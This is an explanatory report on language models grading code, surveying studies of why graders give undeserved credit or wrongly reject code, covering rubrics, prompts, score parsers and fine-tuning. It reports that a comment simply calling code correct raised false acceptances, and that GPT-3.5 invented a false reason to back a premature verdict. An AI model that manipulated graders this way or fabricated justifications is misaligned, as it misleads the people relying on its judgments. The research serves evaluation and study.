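Tong and Zhang had GPT-3.5 assess the stub step by step, with a reference solution in the prompt. Its explanation had four parts:

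1. It described the task and how the reference solution works.
2. It noted that the submitted code "does not contain any implementation".
3. It explained what the code should do and wrote a complete function.
4. It concluded, "This code snippet covers the required functionalities".

By the last part of its explanation, the model was using "this code snippet" to mean the function it had just written. CodeJudge feeds the explanation into a second prompt, which asks whether the submitted code is correct. Praise for the repaired function therefore counted as evidence for the stub, even though the model had already given the reason to reject the stub.

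Tong and Zhang don't report how often this happened. Adding the step-by-step instruction to CodeJudge lowered its accuracy on HumanEval tasks from 81.6% to 78.6% with a reference solution, and from 74.4% to 72.2% without one. But they also found other faults in step-by-step prompting, so we don't know how much of the drop came from repairs. ICE-Score's 2.0 for the letter-sorting stub could have the same cause, but we can't check because that grader returned only a number, with no explanation.

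Models also correct submissions that contain almost no code. In *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (2025), a study of feedback on students' Java exercises, one student submitted a nearly empty answer and wrote in a comment that the task was too difficult. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, ignored the comment and produced an ordinary correction.

A repair can also replace much of the original code. Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, compared fixes by three GPT-5-family models with the programmers' own fixes, using about 3,000 submissions to the contest site Codeforces. The models tended to change more lines than necessary and sometimes wrote an entirely new solution. A grade based on such a repair mostly reflects the model's code rather than the programmer's.

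Experiments have found that asking graders to fix the code makes them stricter rather than more lenient. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found that models asked to explain and fix code tended to assume it had defects, even when it was correct. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated a later experiment by the same researchers with six current models. Asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections from 10.6% to 16.0%, while false acceptances hardly changed, going from 1.0% to 0.8%. Some of the rejected programs that had been labeled correct turned out to have real defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rise in false rejections was smaller, from 3.7% to 5.9%.

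Farrag's wrong programs had planted defects but did compile, so the experiment doesn't show how the six models would treat a stub. It does show that writing a fix doesn't always lead a grader to accept the original program. In the vowel example, the model made a more specific error by mixing up which program it was judging. The example shows that an older model can make this error, but not how often it happens or whether newer models make it too.

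### Misreading what the code does

Tong and Zhang also examined 600 cases in which CodeJudge gave the wrong verdict, many of them on difficult problems from programming competitions. They sorted the errors into three groups:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| The model misread the logic of the code | 52.83% |
| The model misread the task's requirements | 26.42% |
| The model demanded error handling that the task didn't need | 20.75% |

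The last group makes a grader too harsh, because the grader deducts marks when code doesn't check for inputs the task never mentions. The other two can make it too harsh or too lenient. For example, Tong and Zhang describe a model claiming that code implements some logic when it doesn't, which would earn undeserved credit. They don't report how many of the 600 errors were false acceptances. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 600, so they probably leave out some cases.

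In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) had eight models judge Java and Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark with tests. They then separately examined 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections by each model. In 37% of the false acceptances, the model had missed wrong behavior in the code, such as a failure to check for null values when the task explicitly requested it. In 33% of the false rejections, the model had invented faults, for example by criticizing statements that weren't in the function, and in another 19% it had misunderstood statements that were there.

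These categories rely partly on the models' explanations, which can be misleading. In another of Tong and Zhang's examples, the task was to find the largest integer in a list that appears at least as many times as its own value. The submitted code counted how often each integer appeared and checked the condition correctly. GPT-3.5's response began with the verdict that the code didn't meet the requirements, then gave the false reason that the code ignored frequency. Tong and Zhang conclude that the model made up evidence to support its initial verdict. A premature verdict of "correct" could lead to false praise in the same way, though their example shows only a false rejection.

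To test whether correct verdicts reflected understanding, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had both accepted and made two new versions of each, one with a small bug and one that was written differently but behaved the same. Each model rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the equivalent Java versions and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5 rejected about half. Some of the apparent success at finding bugs may therefore come from a tendency to reject any altered code.

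GPT-4-turbo did much worse in the main experiment than in this test, accepting half of the wrong Java functions. This may be because a bug inserted into finished code often clashes with the lines around it, whereas a wrong function that a model writes from scratch may follow the same mistaken idea throughout. Crupi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Predicting a normal result for code that crashes

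A grader that doesn't run code has to predict what the code would do. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) tested this skill in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* They gave models short Python functions with an input for each and asked for the output. They then altered the inputs and used a separate test for those that made a function raise an error. The table shows how often three models predicted the right result. For crashes, a prediction counted as correct if it identified the error.

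| Model | Original inputs | Altered inputs, no crash | Altered inputs, crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 48.6% |

All three models were much worse at predicting crashes than normal results. Spiess and colleagues suggest that, because the form of the question calls for an output, models may supply a plausible one even when the real result is an error. The models had to complete a statement that the function's result equals some value, and a crash does not fit naturally into that statement.

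A grader that predicts a normal output in this way would give credit to code that never returns one. It could misjudge the letter-sorting function that always raises a `TypeError`, for example, because the intended result is obvious from the code. But predicting an output and grading a program are different tasks, and a model may detect more crashes when prompted to judge whether the code works. The researchers also used each model's default settings, which may differ in how much reasoning the model does before it answers. This may partly explain why the smallest of the three models did best on crashes.

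Models find it harder to predict what larger programs will do. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 480 questions about what happens when tests run in 12 real Python projects. The best model got 37.7% right. The researchers found that 93% of its 299 wrong answers were errors about the program's behavior rather than slips in formatting or arithmetic. A common error was to include behavior that never took place.

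Many of these questions were harder than any a grader needs to answer. Some asked for every line a program executes, in order, whereas a grader can reject a snippet after finding one obvious fault. Models also did relatively well on questions about exceptions. Given these results, misprediction is a plausible cause of undeserved credit even with models from 2026, but neither study measured its effect on grades.

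### Inferring purpose from names

A function called `largest` probably finds the largest of something, so the name is usually good evidence of what the code does. In a stub, it is almost the only evidence. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when names and code disagree. The researchers replaced the names in a program with names from an unrelated one, leaving its behavior unchanged. They then showed a model the program and had it choose between the correct description and the unrelated program's description. As a control, they also tried neutral placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`.

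| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

When placeholders replaced the original names, the three stronger models were almost as accurate as before, so they could identify these programs from the code alone. Misleading names still made them choose the wrong description in more than a fifth of cases. This is good evidence that names can make a model misread code it would otherwise have understood.

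Shen and colleagues also ran a test closer to grading, in which models judged whether a single description matched the code. None of the four models accepted an unrelated description when the code kept its original names. With misleading names, Llama 3 70B accepted 18% of unrelated descriptions, while the other three accepted less than 4%. More often, misleading names caused models to reject correct descriptions. The same reliance on names could earn credit for a wrong program with a suitable name, but testing this would require giving graders the same wrong program under both a neutral name and a suitable one.

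Names had little effect when the code itself made the answer clear. Shen and colleagues asked three models to identify a variable's type, such as text or a number, in code where nearby lines showed the type. Giving the variable a misleading name changed accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. So a misleading name may matter less when a fault is visible in one line than when the reader has to infer the program's purpose.

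Removing names can also make it harder for models to predict what code does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) hid the names in programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, without changing how the programs behaved. First-attempt accuracy at predicting their output fell from 85.4% to 71.2%. Dependence on names varies widely among recent models. When Spiess and colleagues replaced names with common but irrelevant ones, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to about 76%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell by less than one point.

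Most of the models Shen and Le tested date from 2025 or earlier, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a related problem in the newer Claude Opus 4.6. When the model reconstructed deliberately obscured code, it kept plausible but wrong names.

### Lacking information about the task or project

Some false acceptances result from missing or ambiguous information rather than careless reading. Crupi and colleagues attributed 32% of the false acceptances they examined to missing context, where a correct solution had to use particular objects or other code elements from the project and the model lacked that information. Another 27% involved ambiguous task descriptions. If a description can mean two things and the tests accept only one, a grader may reasonably approve a function that fails them. Crupi and colleagues don't regard those cases as real failures of the grader.

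Missing context also makes some non-running code hard to condemn. Consider this function:

```
def highest_price(path):
    prices = load_prices(path)
    return max(prices)
```

If the project defines or imports `load_prices`, the function may be correct. If the model that wrote the code invented the name, the function raises an error when called. The snippet looks the same in both cases. A missing import creates the same uncertainty, because the import may be at the top of a file the grader never sees. Rejecting every unfamiliar name would penalize much working code. Crupi and colleagues found false rejections of that kind too, including complaints about parts of Java's standard library.

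A model may rely on the name of a function or variable when it can't see the definition. Shen and colleagues tested this by giving neutral names to functions and variables defined outside the code and adding lines that linked these names to the originals. All four models did worse on both description tasks than in a control that added similar but useless lines. The researchers treat this only as supporting evidence because the drop was usually small and the added lines differed between the two versions.

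Graders make many errors even when no context is missing. Crupi and colleagues repeated their analysis on 80 Java and 58 Python functions that needed nothing beyond the standard library, and their conclusions about the models' accuracy didn't change. They therefore ruled out missing context as a major influence on grading ability. This is compatible with the 32%, which describes individual errors in a sample that included functions with outside dependencies. Uncertainty about missing context is also no reason to give credit on a self-contained task. If the task is to write one line that prints the largest number in `xs`, there is no other code that might define `maximum`.

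### Responding to comments, names and length

The most direct experiments on grading changed only the surface of the code. For *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 200 contest tasks in each of five languages, with one correct and one wrong human-written solution per task. They removed the comments, had six models judge each program, and then repeated the test with six changes that don't affect what a program does.

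The top row of the table shows the false acceptance rate for wrong Python programs before any change, and the other rows show how many percentage points each change added or removed.

| Change | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (rate) | 36.9% | 36.5% | 19.3% | 16.5% |
| Comment calling the code correct | +12.1 | +11.7 | +15.4 | +25.4 |
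| Comment suggesting an expert author | +2.3 | +3.3 | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| Variable names replaced by random letters | +7.7 | +11.7 | +11.7 | +1.6 |
| One unused function added | −4.1 | +6.7 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | −7.9 | −4.3 | −6.1 | −1.4 |
| Comment describing a different task | −19.4 | −13.0 | −4.8 | −9.5 |

A comment that simply called the code correct had the largest positive effect and more than doubled Llama's false acceptance rate. The average effects were similar in all five languages, and larger models weren't consistently more resistant. Because the program's behavior stayed the same, the comment must have caused the verdicts to change. This is the best-established cause, at least for models from 2024 and early 2025.

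A comment describing a different task made models more likely to reject wrong code, but also much more likely to reject correct code. GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Python programs fell from 84.7% to 60.5%. The model seems to have relied too heavily on the comment to judge what the program did. The same tendency might raise scores for irrelevant code with a comment that restates the requested task, but Moon and colleagues didn't test that combination.

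Length affected grading once the additions were large enough. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.0 Flash, Moon and colleagues added eight unused functions to each Python program, which made the wrong ones about five times as long. The false acceptance rate rose from 36.5% to about 53%. The model also accepted more of the correct programs, so it was more lenient overall. This leniency could help long, irrelevant answers get credit, but it can't explain credit for stubs, which are very short.

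The effect of random names is harder to interpret. In the same follow-up, names of two or more random letters made Gemini more likely to accept both correct and wrong programs, and longer names had a stronger effect. Moon and colleagues suggest that the model may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. The results would also fit another explanation, that meaningless names hide faults and a model tends to accept code when it can't find any.

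Asking Gemini to write test cases before judging the code helped only a little. With the test cases, a comment calling the code correct raised false acceptances by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 without them. But average accuracy on the unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to about 66.8%, because the model rejected more correct code.

Language models may also be more likely to accept code written by other models. Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo accepted about 53% of human-written Java solutions, compared with 72% of all correct Java functions. They suggest that human code may seem less natural to a model. However, the human solutions covered every task, while the models' correct solutions probably came mostly from easier tasks, so the gap may reflect difficulty rather than style.

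### Overlooking syntax errors

None of these experiments explains why a grader would overlook a missing bracket. Moon and colleagues left out programs with compile errors because they considered those programs easy to identify. Farrag also excluded programs that didn't compile, because their labels couldn't be checked by running them. This removed 277 of the 528 distinct wrong programs from one benchmark.

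*Open, Small, Rigmarole* suggests that small models can have trouble spotting such errors. Llama 3.2 3B hardly ever detected errors such as `if (size = 0)`, which assigns 0 to `size` instead of comparing the two. Java's parser accepts that line, but its compiler rejects it because the result is a number rather than true or false. The model also reported missing semicolons where Java doesn't require them.

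Language models may misread broken code as useful because they can recover the meaning of imperfect text without checking its grammar. Zhuo relied on this ability when designing ICE-Score to read badly formatted code. It helps a grader see what the author intended, but a model that reads past a missing bracket may not check whether the code would run. Testing this explanation would require pairs of programs that are identical except for a syntax error.

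Sometimes the prompt tells the grader to overlook the error. Jin and Chen's prompts told models to ignore indentation, which was the fault in most of the programs that Farrag excluded. In 40 of these programs, only the indentation differed from the supposedly correct version, and 28 of those 40 would have been correct once repaired. The benchmark labeled all 28 as wrong, so it would have counted a grader as mistaken if the grader followed the prompt and accepted them.

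## How do the prompt, the rubric and the score parser change the credit given?

A language model's grade depends on the prompt and the rubric, which a person writes, and on the score parser, a small program that finds the number in the model's reply or calculates it. Each of these can add or remove credit, however well the model analyzed the code.

### A parser that turns failed readings into credit

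When Zhuo had ICE-Score explain its reasoning step by step, the score no longer arrived as a bare number, so a parser had to extract it. The published version works roughly like this:

1. If the whole reply is a number, return that number.
2. Otherwise, keep the sentences that contain "score" or the name of the criterion, such as "usefulness", and collect the numbers in them.
3. If only one value turns up, return it. If there are several, return the most frequent.
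4. If that doesn't settle on a score, return 0 if the reply contains "N/A", and 1 if it doesn't.

The last step gives a point to code that the model may never have scored. Even an empty reply earns 1 out of 4.

The parser can also miss a score that a person would easily read. If the reply is "Usefulness: 0, because the code is irrelevant", the parser splits it at the spaces and gets "0,". It doesn't recognize this as a number because of the comma, so it returns 1. It also returns 1 for "I would rate this snippet 0", which contains neither keyword. The fallback can lower the score of good code too, since a 4 followed by a comma also becomes a 1.

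Zhuo acknowledges that the extraction rules may not be optimal, but doesn't report how often the parser defaulted to 1. So a step-by-step score of 1 could be the model's judgment or a parsing failure. CodeJudge avoids most of this problem in its correct-or-wrong mode by following the model's analysis with a second prompt that requests only "Yes" or "No". Tong and Zhang found no replies that their parser couldn't interpret.

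Unreadable replies remain a problem with some small models. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had models choose the better of two pieces of code and state the choice in a fixed format. A small Qwen model specialized for code followed the format about 99% of the time, but a general-purpose Qwen model did so only about 44% of the time. It often kept writing until it reached the output limit. If unreadable replies had been given a fallback score, more than half of that model's results would have been fallback scores.

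Leaving out the failures can also distort the results. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi et al., 2026) excluded students whose exams the grader failed to mark. This usually removed at most three students, but in one run with long prompts it removed 334. Human graders had given those students an average of 32.8 points, compared with 28.0 for the rest, so the run covered a weaker group than the full class. It is safer to record a failed reading as missing, try again, and report how many failures remain.

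### How CodeJudge turns faults into marks

In its graded mode, CodeJudge gives the model a list of common faults and has it name the ones it finds. Each fault has a fixed severity, and a formula converts the faults named into a score.

| Severity | Faults | Points deducted from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Missing import, no error handling, inefficient code | 0 |
| Small | Unhandled edge case | 5 |
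| Major | Logic error | 50 |
| Fatal | Undefined function or variable, incomplete code | 100 |

With *s* small, *m* major and *f* fatal faults, the intended score is

max(0, 1 − (5*s* + 50*m* + 100*f*) / 100).

The paper's printed formula has a sign error. It defines the penalty as a negative number and then subtracts it, so one major fault would give a score of 1.5. Tong and Zhang's reported scores follow the intended formula.

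The letter-sorting function crashes on every input but received 0.50, the score left after one major fault. The rubric bases severity on the type of fault, even when the effect is the same. All the function's names are defined and its code is complete, so its mistake counts as a logic error. It would be fatal by the reasoning Tong and Zhang give for the fatal category, which is that such faults often crash the program or stop it from compiling.

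CodeJudge deducts nothing for a missing import and everything for an undefined function, even though both cause a `NameError`. Without `import math`, `print(math.sqrt(x))` fails just as `print(maximum(xs))` does when `maximum` is undefined. Tong and Zhang argue that code without its imports still does what the task asks, which is reasonable for a snippet that will go into a file that already has the import. But Nogueira and colleagues found that C++ programs with a missing import often have other faults.

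The table applies the formula to the four examples from the start, where the task was to find the largest number in `xs`. It assumes that the model reports exactly one fault for each.

| Code | Fault | CodeJudge score (0 to 1) | Usefulness (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print(max(xs)` | Incomplete code | 0 | 3 |
| `print(maximum(xs))` | Undefined function | 0 | 3 |
| `def largest(xs): pass` | Incomplete code | 0 | 0, or 1 at most |
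| `print(len(xs))` | Logic error | 0.50 | 0, or 1 at most |

Only the irrelevant code gets credit, while the two answers that need a tiny repair get none. Tong and Zhang tested the graded mode against usefulness, and these scores fit it poorly.

The score also depends on how the model counts errors. If it describes one mistake as two logic errors, the score drops from 0.50 to 0. Tong and Zhang chose these deductions because the resulting scores had the best correlation on 32 HumanEval tasks, not because code with a logic error is worth half as much as correct code. The fault list did improve how the scores ranked the code. On the CoNaLa usefulness ratings, with GPT-3.5 and no reference solution, CodeJudge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.538, compared with 0.465 when the model was simply asked for a score from 0 to 4.

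### Grading the whole rubric or one point at a time

The same rubric can produce very different marks depending on how the grader receives it. *Rubric Is All You Need* (Pathak, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 80 students' answers to a Java exam worth 35 marks. The rubric divided the work into steps worth one or two marks each, with no partial marks within a step.

When an OpenAI model received the whole rubric in one prompt, its marks averaged about 3 points above those of the human graders. When it received one step at a time, its marks averaged 11.5 points below theirs, even though the prompt told it to be liberal. Pathak and colleagues suggest that a model given a single criterion tends to refuse the mark unless the code meets that criterion completely. Grading one step at a time also reduced agreement on the order of students, from a tau of 0.773 to 0.637.

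Both prompts included instructions to treat syntax errors as correct and infer what the student meant. A compiler checked the syntax separately, and each error reduced a small allowance of marks. Credit for code that doesn't compile was deliberate, as it is on the AP exam, and the human graders were lenient too. One student lost one mark out of nine for writing `new List<player>()`, which Java rejects because `List` is an interface.

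A question-specific rubric can also help, at least when solutions vary. On 150 submissions to algorithm problems, it gave a tau of 0.675, compared with 0.445 for a general rubric. On the Java exam, where most students followed a similar plan, the two kinds of rubric did about equally well.

### What happens when the prompt forbids partial credit

An obvious response to undeserved credit is to tell the grader not to give any. Habibullah and colleagues tested such an instruction on two exams at a Saudi university:

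- a computer vision exam taken by 570 students, scored out of 35
- a machine learning exam taken by 1,038 students, scored out of about 65

Two people had marked every submission independently. The grader received the question, rubric, reference solution and student's code, but not the code's output. Nobody ran the code during grading.

Habibullah and colleagues measured error as the average gap between the model's total and the mean of the two human totals. With a neutral prompt, the best model on the computer vision exam, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, had an error of 1.64 points, while the two humans differed from each other by 2.61 on average. This comparison favors the model, because averaging two human marks cancels out some of their errors. In a fairer comparison, the model differed from individual human graders by about 2.1 points on average, which is still less than the humans differed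 from each other.

The neutral prompt called the model a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict version called it harsh and added a rule to give the lowest defensible score to work that was incomplete, buggy or different from the rubric. It also added the rule "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

The table shows the errors of eight models under both prompts. Habibullah and colleagues treat a grader as unusable when its error reaches about three times the gap between human graders, which is 8 points on the first exam and 15.7 on the second.

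| Model | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine learning exam, neutral | Machine learning exam, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.14 | 9.82 | 10.64 | 5.42 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 5.66 | 21.02 | 5.60 | 18.49 |
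| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |

On the vision exam, the strict prompt made 14 of the 17 open models unusable. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B awarded an average of 0.56 points out of 35. The closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic graded more harshly but remained usable. Model size didn't predict how well a model graded under the strict prompt. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, did far worse than some models a tenth of its size.

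Many of these zeros were plainly wrong. Both human graders gave one student 12 out of 12 on the first question, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave 0. Its explanation described most tasks as correctly completed and listed marks that added up to 10. A parser that totaled the listed marks would have given the student 10 points.

The strict rule is reasonable if the score is meant to measure functional correctness. But a model that only reads the code can't reliably tell whether it runs. Nobody ran the submissions, so the study can't show how many of the zeros went to code that failed. It does show that the rule led many models to give students fewer marks than human graders thought they deserved.

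### Which sentence did the damage?

Habibullah and colleagues tested three models with each rule alone and with both together, to separate the two rules' effects. All four prompts called the model "harsh". The table shows the errors on the vision exam, where giving every student zero produces an error of about 26.

| Model | Neutral prompt | "Harsh" only | Plus lowest defensible score | Plus no partial credit | Both rules |
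|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

Calling the model harsh added less than two points of error. The ban on partial credit alone made Mistral and Llama stop grading, while the lowest-score rule harmed Qwen's grading more. Calling the model a "fair" teaching assistant didn't help when the rules stayed in place, and Mistral still had an error of 25.05. Two other strict-sounding prompts, which demanded precision but included neither rule, each made only two of 13 models unusable.

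Conflicting instructions may be one cause, because the rubric awards marks for each part and the strict rule forbids them. Habibullah and colleagues read the explanations behind two models' zeros on the first question and found contradictions that fit this account, as 20% of one model's explanations and 43% of the other's listed marks the student had earned. But if the conflict were the main cause, removing the detailed mark breakdown should have reduced the error, and it instead increased the error for all five models tested, from 9.66 to 15.58 for GLM-4-32B. The breakdown may have kept the scores higher, but the study doesn't settle the cause.

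### Why the same rule improved some grades

On the machine learning exam, the strict prompt made ten of the 17 open models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 gave too many marks. The strict rules lowered their marks, which canceled out much of the earlier error for some models. Qwen3-Coder-30B, for example, went from an average of 10.4 points too high to 1.6 points too low, and its error fell from 11.12 to 5.58.

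This doesn't mean those models became better at telling good code from bad. The strict prompt tripled Qwen2.5-72B's error on the vision exam but halved it on the machine learning exam. An instructor who had tried the prompt only on the machine learning exam would have had good reason to adopt it.

A lenient prompt can create undeserved credit in the same way. On the machine learning exam, it made the inexpensive Gemini Flash-Lite over-mark by 17.8 points on average, compared with 6.0 under the neutral prompt. GPT-5.5's average over-marking rose from 1.2 points to 5.8. Whether a grader marks too high or too low on average matters as much as the size of its errors. On the vision exam, Flash-Lite's errors were similar in size under the lenient and strict prompts, but the lenient prompt gave students about four points too many and the strict prompt about five too few.

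### Repairing the grader with human marks

Habibullah and colleagues first tried to fix the strict grader with more prompting. They tested this on the first 100 students of the vision exam, using four of the models that had failed. Grading one rubric item at a time brought only one of the four back into the usable range. They also had the model grade each answer under both prompts, then settle any differences using a third, neutral prompt. This brought errors back to roughly their level under the neutral prompt alone, but at three times the cost.

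Fine-tuning worked much better. Habibullah and colleagues trained five open models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on about 3,900 human-marked answers from both exams. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They tested the models on students whose work was not in the training data.

Training reduced the average error from 5.54 to 1.87 on the vision exam and from 7.95 to 3.41 on the machine learning exam. Harsh prompts also largely stopped affecting the results, raising the error by at most 0.32 points across all five models. Before training, the strict prompt raised Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's error on the vision exam from 4.06 to 23.81. After training, its error was 1.89 with the neutral prompt and 1.85 with the strict one. The lenient prompt still had some effect, adding as much as 1.81 points for one model.

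Some of the improvement carried over to new material. Training on the vision exam alone reduced the average error on the machine learning exam from 7.95 to 5.36, though training on that exam's own marks reduced it to 3.54. Both exams came from the same university, so performance elsewhere could be worse. Few courses have thousands of double-marked answers to train on.

The models' stability is also a drawback, because they learned the leniency of these human graders and stayed lenient when told to be strict. An instructor who wanted to give no marks to code that doesn't run probably couldn't get that result by changing the prompt.

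### Does a reference solution reduce undeserved credit?

A grader can use a reference solution to see what is missing from an answer. Having one kept Gemini Flash-Lite from giving a considerable amount of undeserved credit. On the vision exam, the model under-marked by 1.78 points on average with a reference and over-marked by 3.30 points without one. Removing the reference also raised its error from 3.34 to 4.13 on that exam and from 7.53 to 12.46 on the machine learning exam.

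The reference had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Removing it reduced the model's error on the vision exam from 7.49 to 3.12. With the reference, the model had often deducted marks for harmless differences, such as different variable names or a different order of layers in a neural network. On the machine learning exam, removing the reference hardly changed the model's error (4.57 to 4.73).

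Tong and Zhang's results with GPT-3.5 are also mixed. The table shows Kendall's tau for two graders on four datasets.

| Dataset | What the scores should match | CodeJudge, no reference | CodeJudge, with reference | ICE-Score, no reference | ICE-Score, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa | Human usefulness ratings | 0.538 | 0.457 | 0.462 | 0.253 |
| HumanEval-X | Test results | 0.502 | 0.612 | 0.349 | 0.475 |
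| APPS | Test results | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.140 | 0.224 |
| BigCodeBench | Test results | 0.317 | 0.392 | 0.117 | 0.321 |

The reference solution helped both graders on all three datasets with tests and hurt both on CoNaLa. Tong and Zhang suggest that on CoNaLa the model gave too much weight to differences between the answer and the reference. Many CoNaLa tasks have several good one-line solutions, so a snippet can be useful without resembling the reference. On the harder programming tasks, the reference may give the grader information it lacks about what a correct solution looks like.

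Zhuo's results are more mixed. Adding the reference left ICE-Score's tau on CoNaLa almost unchanged. In the correctness test, the average within-task tau also barely changed, but tau across all tasks combined rose from 0.313 to 0.409.

A reference is more likely to help when the score measures correctness and the task is hard. It is riskier when the score measures usefulness or when good solutions can look very different. Its effect on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also varied between two exams of the same general kind, so the only dependable way to decide whether to use one is to grade a sample with and without the reference and compare both sets of scores with human marks or tests.

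### Does step-by-step grading help?

ICE-Score improved slightly when Zhuo added "Step-by-step Evaluation:" to the prompt. Its average tau on CoNaLa rose from 0.556 to 0.561 without a reference and from 0.554 to 0.571 with one. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 helped more, raising tau to 0.612 without a reference. The step-by-step scores also went through the parser that returns 1 when it can't determine a score, so they may understate or overstate the effect of the reasoning.

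A similar instruction slightly lowered CodeJudge's accuracy. It may have added little because CodeJudge already has the model analyze the code before giving a verdict, whereas ICE-Score normally returns a score immediately.

Newer models can do this reasoning internally before they reply. Turning it on for Gemini Flash-Lite reduced its error on the vision exam from 3.34 to 2.05 and nearly eliminated its under-marking. On the machine learning exam, the error fell from 7.53 to 5.37. It also reduced the harm from the strict prompt, lowering the error from 5.75 to 3.73. The stronger Gemini 3 Flash Preview did not improve on the first 100 students, where its error was 1.23 without the extra reasoning and 1.39 with it.

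Describing an answer as carefully reasoned can also affect the verdict. Zhao and colleagues left the code unchanged but added a note to the prompt saying that the first of two answers came with detailed step-by-step reasoning. On code-generation tasks, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B from 61.0% to 73.8% when the first answer was correct, and lowered it from 44.3% to 31.7% when the second was correct. A note calling the first answer a refined version had a larger effect, reducing accuracy in the second case to 16.8%. The model was small and was choosing between two answers, so these results don't show how many points such a note would add to a single score. But telling the grader where an answer came from, or how much work went into it, could earn credit for code that hasn't improved.

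## How often do graders accept wrong code today?

Most current models rarely accept wrong code that compiles, and rejecting working code is now the more common error. In November 2026, Farrag found that six models together accepted 1.0% of buggy Python and Java programs. That same month, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) reported that 11 of 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of buggy circuit designs. A few years earlier, one of the best graders available accepted up to half of the wrong code it was given. Neither new result covers programs that fail to compile, so the improvement may not extend to them.

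### Older models accepted up to half

Crupi and colleagues tested eight older models as graders. GPT-4-turbo was the best, but it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and 35% of the wrong Python ones. It also rejected 28% of the correct Java functions and 54% of the correct Python ones, so it was more likely to reject Python code whether or not the code was correct. The smallest model, DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, accepted 79% of the wrong Java functions and 82% of the correct ones, so it could barely tell them apart.

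To summarize both kinds of error in one number, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of verdicts on which the grader and the tests agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if the grader assigned the same number of acceptances and rejections at random.

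Suppose a grader with GPT-4-turbo's Java error rates grades 100 correct and 100 wrong functions. It accepts 72 of the correct ones and rejects 50 of the wrong ones, so its verdicts match the tests on 122 of 200 functions, or 61%. Random verdicts would match 50% of the time, because half the functions are correct. Kappa, which is 1 for full agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is therefore (0.61 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.22.

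On the actual mix of functions, GPT-4-turbo's kappa was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. Changing the prompt made little difference. Across four prompts, including one from CodeJudge, its kappa ranged from 0.15 to 0.21 for Java and from 0.05 to 0.11 for Python.

These figures assume the tests are right, but tests can pass stubs. Before the experiment, Crupi and colleagues submitted functions with empty bodies to the benchmark's 230 Java tasks. The empty function passed every test for nine tasks, and a single line such as `return null;` passed every test for another 17. If the researchers had kept those tasks, a grader would have been marked wrong for correctly rejecting a stub.

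### Models that reason before answering

In 2024 and 2025, developers released models that reason at length before they answer. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these models are better graders. The study showed 26 models pairs of answers to the same contest problem. In each pair, one answer passed every test and the other failed at least one. The model had to pick the working answer, so guessing would be right half the time.

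| Model | Reasons at length first? | Working answer picked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 53.2% |
| Self-Taught 70B, trained as a judge | No | 57.4% |
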